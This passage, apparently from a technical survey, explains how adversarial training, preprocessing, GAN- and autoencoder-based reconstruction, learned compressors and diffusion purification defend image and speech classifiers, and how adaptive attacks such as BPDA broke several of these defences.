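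The best earlier network of the same design had trained on 100 million images from an older diffusion model and reached 88.74% clean accuracy and 66.11% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues used 50 million images from the newer model, with the same number of passes over the data, and reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. In a smaller network, one million of the newer images gave about the same robust accuracy as 100 million of the older ones, and 3.6 points more clean accuracy. The quality of the generated images seems to matter a great deal, even though people could not tell the two kinds apart.

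Both failure rates were roughly half those of the 2017 network. The model misclassified 6.8% of images without an attack, and attacks flipped its answer on 22.6%. The real improvement is probably larger, since AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack used in 2017.

In this approach the generative model is no longer needed once the classifier is in use. An attacker faces an ordinary network without randomness, whose exact gradients are easy to compute, so testing it avoids most of the difficulties of testing a purifier. Each prediction still takes one run of the classifier, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that diffusion purification requires at least tens of times more computation per prediction. A purifier, however, can be placed in front of an existing classifier without retraining it.

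Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also use what the diffusion model computes internally. They give the frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy version of each clean training image and record its internal representation, the list of numbers partway through the network. They then train the classifier so that its own representation of the attacked image points in a similar direction:

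$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\!\big(p(h_{\text{attacked}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $p$ is a small network that translates between the two representations, and $\lambda$ is 1.2. In their largest CIFAR-10 experiment, the method raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The gains are small but appeared on every dataset and network they tried, including ImageNet. To test whether learning from noisy images was enough by itself, they replaced the diffusion model with a similar network trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of the baseline without any such target.

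In another experiment in the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a diffusion model's frozen representations and fixed the random noise so that it could not mask the gradients. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was far less robust than adversarially trained networks.

The clean accuracy of 95.13% is about what Mądry and colleagues got from ordinary training in 2017. So a conflict between robust and accurate features cannot explain most of the loss in clean accuracy from early adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Much of that loss came from too little data and less capable networks. There is still a gap between 95.13% and the best ordinary classifiers, which are now close to 100%.

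### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, which differed in how closely their output matched real CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted the loss under attack to formulas like

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E ,$$

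where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$. With good images, the best use of extra compute is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

Earlier networks had been too large for the amount of data. With the same training compute, a network less than a third of the size beat the previous record by about one percentage point. Scaling up further gave 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

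That is roughly a billion times the compute behind their best network, so the prediction extrapolates very far from one dataset and one family of networks. A better training method could change the constants. Still, nothing so far contradicts the expectation of slow progress. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03%, which is below the 2024 figure, with a different kind of network and less training data.

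To explain the missing 10%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

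The estimate of the human limit is weak because it relies on three raters who all worked on the paper, and its match with the formula could be partly luck. The invalid images are stronger evidence. They show that the usual cap of 8/255 sometimes lets an attacker change what a picture depicts. A purifier would face the same problem, since it cannot reliably restore a class that the image no longer contains.

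### Attacks outside the training budget

The min-max formula covers only the perturbations in $S$. A smaller cap on each pixel allows only perturbations already in $S$, but a larger cap adds some that the network was not trained on. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was trained with a cap of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply at caps just above that.

Training against a cap of 8/255 on each pixel value covers only some of the perturbations that an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows. If the attacker spreads this budget evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each changes by only about 2/255, which is within the cap. The training does not cover perturbations that concentrate on a few pixels. The same budget allows the attacker to change a single value by half its full range, which is about 16 times the cap.

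Two results for the same network design show how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained against attacks measured differently from those it faces. Huang and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' 70.69% network against $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5, and its accuracy was 69.78%. When Wang and colleagues trained a network of this design against $L_2$ attacks of essentially that size, its accuracy under attack was 84.86%, about 15 points higher.

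The network's design also affects robustness, and accuracy under the cap used in training is a poor guide to accuracy under other attacks. Huang and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet with a cap of 4/255. Their accuracies were 49.4% and 51.6% under that cap, but 40.0% and 53.3% under $L_2$ attacks with a budget of 2.0.

*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) goes further, rating adversarial training as no help against unseen attacks and crediting purification with some protection against any attack. Its view of adversarial training is too pessimistic for $L_2$ attacks, as the 69.78% shows. It may be fairer for attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values, which the paper also tests. AToP trains the purifier on adversarial examples and leaves the classifier unchanged.

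### Why speech recognition is harder

Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contains 160,000 numbers, about 52 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Inputs of this size don't rule out adversarial training, since researchers already use it on ImageNet, where a standard input has about 150,000 numbers. But speech recordings vary in length and the output is a sequence, which complicates the attack that generates the training examples.

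Users care about the word error rate, but it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the attack has to raise some other loss. wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from Facebook's AI laboratory, can use the CTC loss, which is based on the total probability of every way of aligning the correct letters with the recording. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, predicts one piece of text at a time from the audio and the preceding text. Its usual loss is computed with the correct preceding text at every step, but in use Whisper continues from its own output, so one wrong word can lead to others. The perturbation that raises the training loss most may therefore not be the one that damages the transcript most, and a network trained against the first may still be weak against the second.

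Modern recognisers also owe much of their accuracy to very large training sets. Training on them already takes a lot of compute, and repeating it with a ten-step attack would take eight or nine times as much. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of recordings takes less, but the recogniser may lose accuracy on accents and background noise missing from that set.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) describes adversarial training for speech recognition as resource-intensive and effective mainly against the kinds of perturbation seen in training. Its experiments compare only preprocessing defences. Adversarial training is easier for speaker identification because each recording has a single label, and Joshi and colleagues have trained speaker models this way.

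### What simple preprocessing removes

Preprocessing works if the perturbation is mostly in parts of the signal that the classifier doesn't need. The simplest example is bit-depth reduction, which rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Going from eight bits to three leaves eight levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 8 and the pixel values are evenly spread. About 78% of the pixels round to the same level as before, and the other 22% jump by a full 36. The average change is still 8, so the attack would, on average, shift the output of a classifier that adds up weighted pixel values by as much as it did without the defence.

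Rounding works much better when the values already cluster around the levels they are rounded to. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them to one bit removes nearly any change smaller than 0.5. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that rounding will work on photographs.

JPEG compression makes better use of clustering. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually in larger steps for finer patterns. In most photographs the strengths of the fine patterns cluster near zero, so rounding sets them to zero and removes small perturbations in them too. The strengths of the coarse patterns are spread over a wide range, so rounding protects them no better than it protects evenly spread pixel values.

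Huang and colleagues note that ordinary image classifiers are often sensitive to fine patterns. An attack that follows a classifier's gradients will put much of its perturbation in those patterns, which is why JPEG compression can help against an attacker who does not know about it. An attacker who knows about it can use coarse patterns instead. Adversarial training makes networks rely more on coarse patterns, so JPEG probably adds little to an adversarially trained network. *Shield* (2018) promotes JPEG as a fast and practical defence, but states that compression is not a cure-all and is not intended to be used alone.

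The corresponding operations on speech discard different things:

| Operation | What it does | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | converts 16,000 samples per second to 8,000 and back | everything above 4,000 Hz |
| Quantising | rounds each sample to a coarser scale | small changes, and very quiet speech |
| Median filtering | replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours | isolated spikes and very fast changes |
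| MP3 | rounds frequencies more coarsely where louder sounds hide the error | detail that listeners are unlikely to hear |
| Opus at low bit rates | describes speech by a compact model of the voice | fine detail that the model does not capture |

MP3 compression saves space by storing less accurately the parts of a sound that people cannot hear, which is where an attacker wants to hide a perturbation. A perturbation that survives compression should therefore tend to be more audible. But speech recognisers use the same frequencies as people do, so a determined attacker still has many options. Resampling is an even weaker defence, because the attacker can keep the whole perturbation below 4,000 Hz and compute exact gradients through the conversion.

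Heavy compression also damages the speech. Prescott and colleagues tested MP3 and Opus against an attack that did not account for the compression. They roughly halved Whisper's word error rate, but wav2vec 2.0 performed worse with them than with no defence.

### Random preprocessing

Some defences randomise the preprocessing because attackers can easily plan around a fixed operation. A defence might resize each image to a random size and pad it with a blank border, or add random noise to an image or a recording. In its summary of the evidence, *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that such defences work against black-box and grey-box attacks but fail against white-box ones.

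Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) set out to explain why in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They first repeated earlier attacks on random defences, but left out EOT's averaging over random draws, and found that it was usually unnecessary. Against random resizing, the original attack used 30,000 gradients per image, while plain PGD succeeded every time with 200. Against random cropping, plain PGD with smaller steps succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000 gradients instead of 30,000. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so taking many small steps already does some averaging.

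EOT did help when there was more randomness. With strong added noise, a targeted attack that averaged ten draws in each of 100 steps succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps without averaging. Testers should still use EOT, but a test without it is not always weak.

Their second argument concerns any random transformation, however strong. Let $t_r$ be the transformation under random draw $r$, and $F$ the classifier. Random transformations lower clean accuracy, so engineers usually retrain the classifier on transformed inputs. Perfect retraining would make the classifier invariant, meaning that

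$$F\big(t_r(x)\big) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and } x .$$

If a preprocessing transformation never changes a classifier's predictions, it also leaves the wrong predictions on adversarial examples unchanged. In general, the less sensitive a classifier is to the transformation, the less protection the transformation provides.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds random noise centred on 1, which raises inputs by 1 on average. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold up to match, and a majority vote over many draws of the noise then cancels its effect. The table gives the results of their formulas for noise with standard deviation 1 and an attacker who may change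 the input by 0.5.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the noise is added and falls again as the classifier adapts. Robust accuracy as usually defined falls when the noise is added, then returns only to its starting level. The noise appears to protect the classifier because it causes errors on many borderline inputs before any attack, and their measure excludes those inputs.

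The pattern also appeared in real networks. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen image transformations in a row, using up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90% but raised the attacks' success rate to nearly 100%. With added noise, retraining also made attacks much more successful, though the defence still gave some protection.

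Gao and colleagues' argument compares a defended classifier with the same retrained classifier minus the defence, but it does not account for the robustness that retraining itself can add. Retraining cannot add any in the one-number example, because the original threshold is already the best possible. A deep network's boundary is far more irregular, and training on noisy inputs may move it away from the data. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, has a mathematical guarantee of robustness even though its classifier has usually been trained on noise. Gao and colleagues accept it as an exception. Their result is better read as a reason to test the retrained classifier with and without the random step, and to credit the step only with the difference. Consistent with this, Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their own attacks that randomness rarely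 helps a defence that has no principled reason to use it.

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the scores, because it makes each score unreliable, but an attacker with enough queries may work out the transformation and average over it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that preprocessing can also cause wrong answers on unattacked inputs, whereas altering only the reported scores leaves the answers unchanged. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary for general readers, Gao and colleagues found no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attacks. They suggest that keyword spotting might be an exception, because a spoken keyword can be recognised from separate frequency bands. If a system picks its bands at random, the attacker has to fool it in all of them.

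Gao and colleagues also describe a more general solution: a transformation that changes the classifier's answer only on adversarial inputs. The equation above would then hold for clean inputs, preserving accuracy, and fail for adversarial ones. JPEG compression and random noise cannot do this reliably because they treat every input alike, but a generative model that has learned what clean images look like might be able to.

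## Rebuilding images with GANs, autoencoders and learned compressors

In 2017 and 2018, several groups built defences that alter an attacked image to fit a learned model of natural images. They reported high robust accuracy, but other researchers soon broke most of these defences. Newer versions rebuild images much faster, and the best of them keeps some robustness under strong attacks.

### How Defense-GAN works

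A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that compete during training. The generator $G$ turns a short list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives a real or a generated image and estimates the probability that it is real. Training pursues two opposite goals:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

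The discriminator raises this quantity by distinguishing real images from generated ones, and the generator lowers it by producing images that pass as real. Because the code is much shorter than the list of pixel values, the generator's possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images. If training went well, that surface is close to the one formed by natural images.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replace each input with the nearest image on the generator's surface:

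1. Train a GAN on clean images, without using any adversarial examples.
2. For each input $x$, draw $R$ random codes.
3. From each code, take $L$ gradient steps that reduce the squared reconstruction error $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$.
4. Keep the code $z^*$ with the smallest error and give $G(z^*)$ to the classifier.

Each gradient step runs the generator forwards and backpropagates a gradient to the code, so one input takes $R \times L$ passes in each direction, or 2,000 with the usual settings of $R = 10$ and $L = 200$. The $R$ random starts can run in parallel, so the waiting time depends mainly on $L$.

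The search often gets stuck at a poor match, which lowers accuracy on clean images. With 100 steps on MNIST, one classifier got 70.4% of clean images right when the search used one starting point and 99.7% when it used twenty. Too many steps lower accuracy on perturbed images, because a long enough search reproduces part of the perturbation. When Samangouei and colleagues varied the number of steps, $L$, on images with perturbations made for another network, accuracy rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400, then fell to 90.8% at 1,600.

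### What projection removes

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the generator produces the points $z(0.6, 0.8)$, which form a line. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the closest point on the line to an input $(x_1, x_2)$ has the code $z = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. For the input (3, 4), $z$ is 5 and the generator rebuilds the input exactly.

An attacker who adds (0.4, −0.3) to (3, 4) gets (3.4, 3.7). The code is still 5, so the classifier receives (3, 4), without the perturbation. If the attacker instead adds (0.3, 0.4), which has the same length of 0.5, the code becomes 5.5 and the classifier receives (3.3, 4.4), with the whole perturbation intact.

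Projection removes only the part of a perturbation that points away from the learned surface, so an attacker who knows the generator can choose a perturbation that runs along that surface. A more capable generator can rebuild more kinds of clean image, but its surface runs in more directions that the attacker can use, and a generator that could produce every possible image would not remove any perturbation.

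### Defense-GAN's results and how it broke

Samangouei and colleagues tested their defence with adaptive attacks. They gave the attacker all the parameters and the random starting codes, and computed gradients through every step of the search. On MNIST, they used FGSM with a cap of 0.3, a version of FGSM with a random first step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Four classifiers scored between 91.6% and 98.9% with the defence, compared with between 2% and 33% without it. Adversarial training did much worse in the same tests, but it was a weak baseline because they had trained those networks only against FGSM.

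Their own figures contain two signs of gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no perturbation budget, so it should succeed on almost any classifier, yet it failed on more than nine images in ten. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, FGSM perturbations made on a substitute network reduced one defended classifier's accuracy to 47.9%, while FGSM with full knowledge of the defence reduced it only to 87.9%. An attacker with full knowledge could also have used the substitute, so the true robust accuracy was at most 47.9%.

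Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST in two ways. They began by imagining a perfect version that always finds the nearest point on the surface, and searched among the generator's own images for one that fools the classifier:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. They found an adversarial example for every image. On average, the perturbations were 1.46 times as large as those needed against the undefended classifier, an $L_2$ distance of about 2.1 instead of 1.45. A perfect projection would return these images unchanged. The attack exploits the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the generator's surface.

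The same images do not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moves them to other points on the surface. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran BPDA against the real search and reduced accuracy to 55%. This attack exploits a different assumption, that a defence is safe if its exact gradients are useless to an attacker. The successful perturbations had $L_2$ distances of up to about 4.0 and were often larger than those needed without a defence.

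The remaining 55% is an upper limit, since it comes from one attack. Defense-GAN resists the on-surface attack only because its search makes mistakes. A better search would raise clean accuracy but also bring the defence closer to a version with a perfect search, which the attack defeats every time.

### Faster and slower ways to rebuild

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the search with autoencoders trained on clean images. A detector compares each input with its reconstruction and rejects inputs that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. A second autoencoder, the reformer, rebuilds the rest in a single pass. The system can also pick its autoencoders at random from a larger set (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

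Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet resists a grey-box attacker, who knows the design but not the parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated it in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, using perturbations only slightly larger than an undefended network requires. Keeping the parameters secret gives weak protection, because an attacker with similar data can train similar autoencoders. When Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker MagNet's parameters, accuracy on MNIST fell to between 2% and 19%, about as low as with no defence.

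MagNet is also weaker against some attacks that do not account for it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it is less effective against such attacks when they keep the $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values) small.

PixelDefend replaces each pixel in turn with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original. This takes at least 1,024 runs of the generative network for a CIFAR-10 image. Its inventors argued that adversarial examples are improbable images, so moving towards a more probable image nearby should undo the attack. They also assumed that attacks on the whole defence were impractical, an assumption that the BPDA attack exploited to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. BPDA works well against PixelDefend because the rebuilt image always stays close to the input. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially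 trained network gave no extra robustness.

Defense-VAE, another successor to Defense-GAN, uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of likely codes instead of a single one. It is trained on attacked images paired with their clean originals, so the encoder learns to map an attacked image directly to a suitable code. This avoids Defense-GAN's slow search, but makes the defence depend on the attacks used in training. The defence is also easier to attack, because an attacker can easily compute exact gradients through one encoder and one decoder.

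| Defence | What the classifier receives | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | the closest image the search finds on the generator's surface | about 2,000 passes each way |
| MagNet | the reformer's reconstruction, unless the detector rejects the input | one pass through each autoencoder |
| PixelDefend | a more probable image within a fixed distance | at least one run per pixel |
| Defense-VAE | the decoder's reconstruction | one pass |

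APE-GAN rebuilds images with a GAN. Carlini and Wagner report that an existing attack, used without modification, defeated it in every case.

### Choosing the class that rebuilds best

Schott and colleagues proposed analysis by synthesis, which uses generative models in place of an ordinary classifier. They trained one variational autoencoder for each MNIST digit. For each input, the system searches for the best reconstruction each model can produce, then chooses the digit whose reconstruction is closest to the input, with a small correction for how unusual its latent code is.

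The two-pixel example shows why this can be more robust than projection. Suppose class A's model produces the points $z(0.6, 0.8)$ and class B's produces $z(0.8, 0.6)$. The input (3, 4) lies on A's line and is 1.4 away from B's. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4), which the projection left unchanged, moves the input along A's line, so the classification is still A.

A perturbation of length $d$ can change the distance to any surface by at most $d$. If the input lies at distance $d_{\text{right}}$ from the correct class and $d_{\text{wrong}}$ from the nearest other class, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of at least

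$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}}}{2},$$

which is 0.7 in the example. The guarantee requires the search to find the best match for every class, and it is useful only if the distances differ by a wide margin. Handwritten digits meet that condition fairly well. Photographs probably do not, because a model flexible enough to rebuild every cat can also rebuild many dogs quite closely.

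### Why the method did not scale to varied images

Projection can preserve clean accuracy only if the generator can closely reproduce any image users might submit. This is harder for CIFAR-10 photographs, which vary in object, pose, lighting and background, than for MNIST digits, which vary mainly in slant, thickness and shape. The GANs of the time missed much of the variety in CIFAR-10. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that GANs were difficult to train and that a poorly trained one would reduce accuracy on both clean and attacked images. They had some success on centred photographs of faces, but did not claim that the defence worked on CIFAR-10.

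Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, later ran Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy between 8.5% and 9.6% on attacked images, below the 10% expected from guessing. They had made the perturbations for the undefended classifier, without trying to get past the defence. The most likely explanation is that the rebuilt images no longer showed the right object. Processing each image took 3.75 seconds.

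### Image-to-image translation

Zhang and colleagues' own defence avoids the search by using image-to-image translation, which trains a network to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a daytime scene into a night scene. Here the network turns attacked images into clean ones. During training, a discriminator scores the output patch by patch, and two further losses compare it with the clean original, one by pixel values and one by the internal representations of an image classifier. The training set for ImageNet contained 18,000 images attacked with six methods. Rebuilding a CIFAR-10 image takes 3.5 milliseconds, about a thousandth of Defense-GAN's time.

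Zhang and colleagues report that the defence restores ImageNet accuracy from near zero to 72% on average. That figure matches only one of their three classifiers, which averages 72.4% over seven attacks. The other two average 69.3% and 57.3%. They call the attacks white-box, but the attacks were not adaptive, because the attacker computed gradients only through the classifier and not through the translation network.

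Two other defences in the same comparison help in judging the 72%. On the same classifier, wavelet denoising combined with super-resolution, which sharpens an image with a trained network, averages 71.4%. Randomly resizing and padding images averages 65.6%, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that defence to 0% with an adaptive attack. Almost any transformation that disturbs the perturbation does well in this test.

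The results also depend on which attacks the training set includes. A version trained only on PGD examples scored 71.1% against PGD but 27.8% against AutoAttack, while a version trained on AutoAttack examples scored 70.8% against AutoAttack. Training on six attacks addresses this weakness for known methods, but an attacker who computes gradients through the translation network as well would produce perturbations unlike any in the training set.

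Another problem with the CIFAR-10 figures is that accuracy after attack and repair reaches 94.6%, higher than the classifier's 89.6% on clean images. The attacks use the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label. A network trained on thousands of such examples may learn to recognise the class partly from the perturbation. If so, part of the measured accuracy would disappear once the attacker changed methods.

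Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed stable as they raised the attack's budget and number of steps, and took this as evidence of robustness. But the attack targeted the classifier without the defence, and one would expect accuracy to stay stable under an attack that isn't adapted to the defence.

### Learned compressors with realistic output

A learned image compressor is an autoencoder that stores each image in as few bits as possible. Unlike JPEG, it learns from data which details to keep. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such compressors protect ImageNet classifiers, this time against adaptive attacks.

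Their main interest was realism. Training a compressor balances three aims:

$$L = L_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \cdot \text{distortion} - \beta \cdot \text{realism}.$$

$L_{\text{rate}}$ is the number of bits needed. Distortion measures how far each rebuilt image is from its original, while realism measures how closely the rebuilt images as a group resemble natural ones. A compressor with little realism might turn a tree into a green blur, while a realistic one generates plausible leaves that are not the ones in the photograph. The CRDR compressor has an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could compare low and high realism within one network.

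They attacked every learned compressor with exact gradients, and all but one with two forms of BPDA. One form treats the compressor as the identity function, and the other takes its gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor. They also tried attacks designed to distort the rebuilt image, and attacks that compute gradients at a different realism setting from the one in use. The compressors are deterministic, so the attacks did not need to average over random draws.

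The older Hyperprior compressor shows why several attacks were needed. Its clean accuracy was 78.7%, and an exact-gradient attack with a cap of 4/255 left accuracy at 78.8%. An attack on the bare classifier reduced accuracy to 48.8%, and one using gradients from the imitation network reduced it to 1.0%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random noise made no difference to the exact-gradient attack, which confirmed that those gradients were useless.

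CRDR was more robust. Most of the paper's tests use ten attack steps, but Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on 5,000 images. All the attacks reported below use exact gradients and a perturbation cap of 4/255.

| Test | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| clean accuracy | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 steps | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 steps | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 steps | 8.2% | 20.8% |
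| 400 steps | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Accuracy after ten attack steps is roughly twice that after 400, so the ten-step comparisons greatly overstate CRDR's robustness, but the advantage of high realism remains. Higher clean accuracy doesn't fully explain this advantage, because after 400 steps 31% of initially correct classifications remain correct with high realism, compared with 17% with low realism. JPEG, the simple alternative, keeps 71.0% clean accuracy but only 0.3% robust accuracy in the same test.

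Räber and colleagues suggest that realism might help because realistic output stays close to the natural photographs the classifier was trained on, and because the invented details may cover what is left of the perturbation. They used only classifiers with standard pretrained weights, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if the classifier had also been trained on compressed images.

They conclude that the robustness does not come from gradient masking. Exact gradients certainly help an attacker. With 100 steps at a cap of 16/255, they reduced high-realism CRDR to 2.5%, while the imitation network's gradients reduced it only to 8.0%. But some masking probably remains. The loss changes much more abruptly with CRDR than on the bare classifier, and computing gradients at a different realism setting slightly improved the ten-step attack. No test combined that change with 400 steps,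 so the true figure may be below 19.2%.

Repeating the compression adds little robustness. An earlier study by members of the same team had recommended it, and fifty rounds of JPEG seemed to keep accuracy at 67.9% against perturbations capped at 8/255 when the attacker computed gradients through all fifty. But accuracy fell to 7.1% when Räber and colleagues ran all fifty rounds forwards and computed gradients through only one. A single round of JPEG had kept 5.5%, so the other 49 had mostly hidden the gradient from the attacker.

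CRDR is fast enough to be practical. It rebuilds 100 images in 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the classifier itself. Its main drawback is that clean accuracy falls from about 81% to 62%.

It also works badly with adversarial training. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on a public leaderboard, and accuracy fell for all of them, with and without an attack. One large network fell from 79.0% to 77.1% on clean images and from 65.1% to 60.2% on attacked images with perturbations capped at 4/255. Räber and colleagues suggest that the compressor may discard features that robust classifiers rely on, or that these classifiers have become too specialised in uncompressed images and PGD noise.

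## Cleaning images with diffusion models

Diffusion models cover far more of the variety of ordinary photographs than the GANs of 2017 and 2018 did. A purifier that uses a diffusion model also starts from the input image itself, so it doesn't need to search for a latent code. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known design, DiffPure, though researchers still disagree about why it works.

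### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training starts by mixing a clean image $x$ with a known amount of noise:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, and $\epsilon$ contains an independent random number for each value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The time $t$ sets the amount of noise, and $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which noise enters. The image is intact at $t = 0$ and almost entirely noise at $t = 1$, where $\alpha$ is close to zero.

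The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the time, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x(t),t) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2$$

over many images, times and random draws. Many clean images could lie behind one noisy image. The prediction with the smallest expected error averages over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is, so the network has to learn what images usually look like.

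To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and takes many small steps of size $\Delta$ back towards $t = 0$:

$$x(t-\Delta) = x(t) + \beta(t)\Delta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}x(t) - \frac{\epsilon_\theta(x(t),t)}{\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}}\right] + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z .$$

Each step divides the pixel values by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to undo the earlier shrinking, then subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds some fresh noise $z$. If the prediction is accurate, the subtraction lowers the noise variance by twice as much as the fresh noise raises it, so the image gradually becomes cleaner.

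### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure uses only the last part of this process:

1. Take a diffusion model trained on clean images. Neither it nor the classifier has to see any adversarial examples.
2. Choose a time $t^*$, usually a small one.
3. Add noise to the input $x_a$ in a single calculation: $x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$.
4. Run the reverse steps from $t^*$ down to 0.
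5. Give the result to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 runs of the network. Making the steps ten times smaller barely changed robust accuracy. The process draws random numbers when it adds the noise and at every reverse step.

### Choosing t*

DiffPure's noise rate $\beta$ rises linearly with time, by default from 0.1 to 20. Its integral up to time $t$ is $0.1t + 9.95t^2$, which is 0.1095 at $t = 0.1$. At that time, DiffPure has multiplied the image by $e^{-0.1095/2} \approx 0.947$ and added noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-e^{-0.1095}} \approx 0.32$. A perturbation of 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1 is about 0.063 on the scale from −1 to 1, and about 0.059 after the multiplication. The noise's standard deviation is more than five times as large as this perturbation.

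The noise also hides information about the image's true class. Suppose two classes differ in only one pixel value, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. If the noise pushes that value across zero, the noisy image looks more like the wrong class, and even a perfect denoiser will usually produce an image of that class.

| $t^*$ | Image multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise relative to an 8/255 perturbation | Chance that the noise pushes the value across zero |
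|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.17 | 2.8 times | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.32 | 5.4 times | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.887 | 0.46 | 8.3 times | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.78 | 20 times | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.96 | 54 times | 38% |

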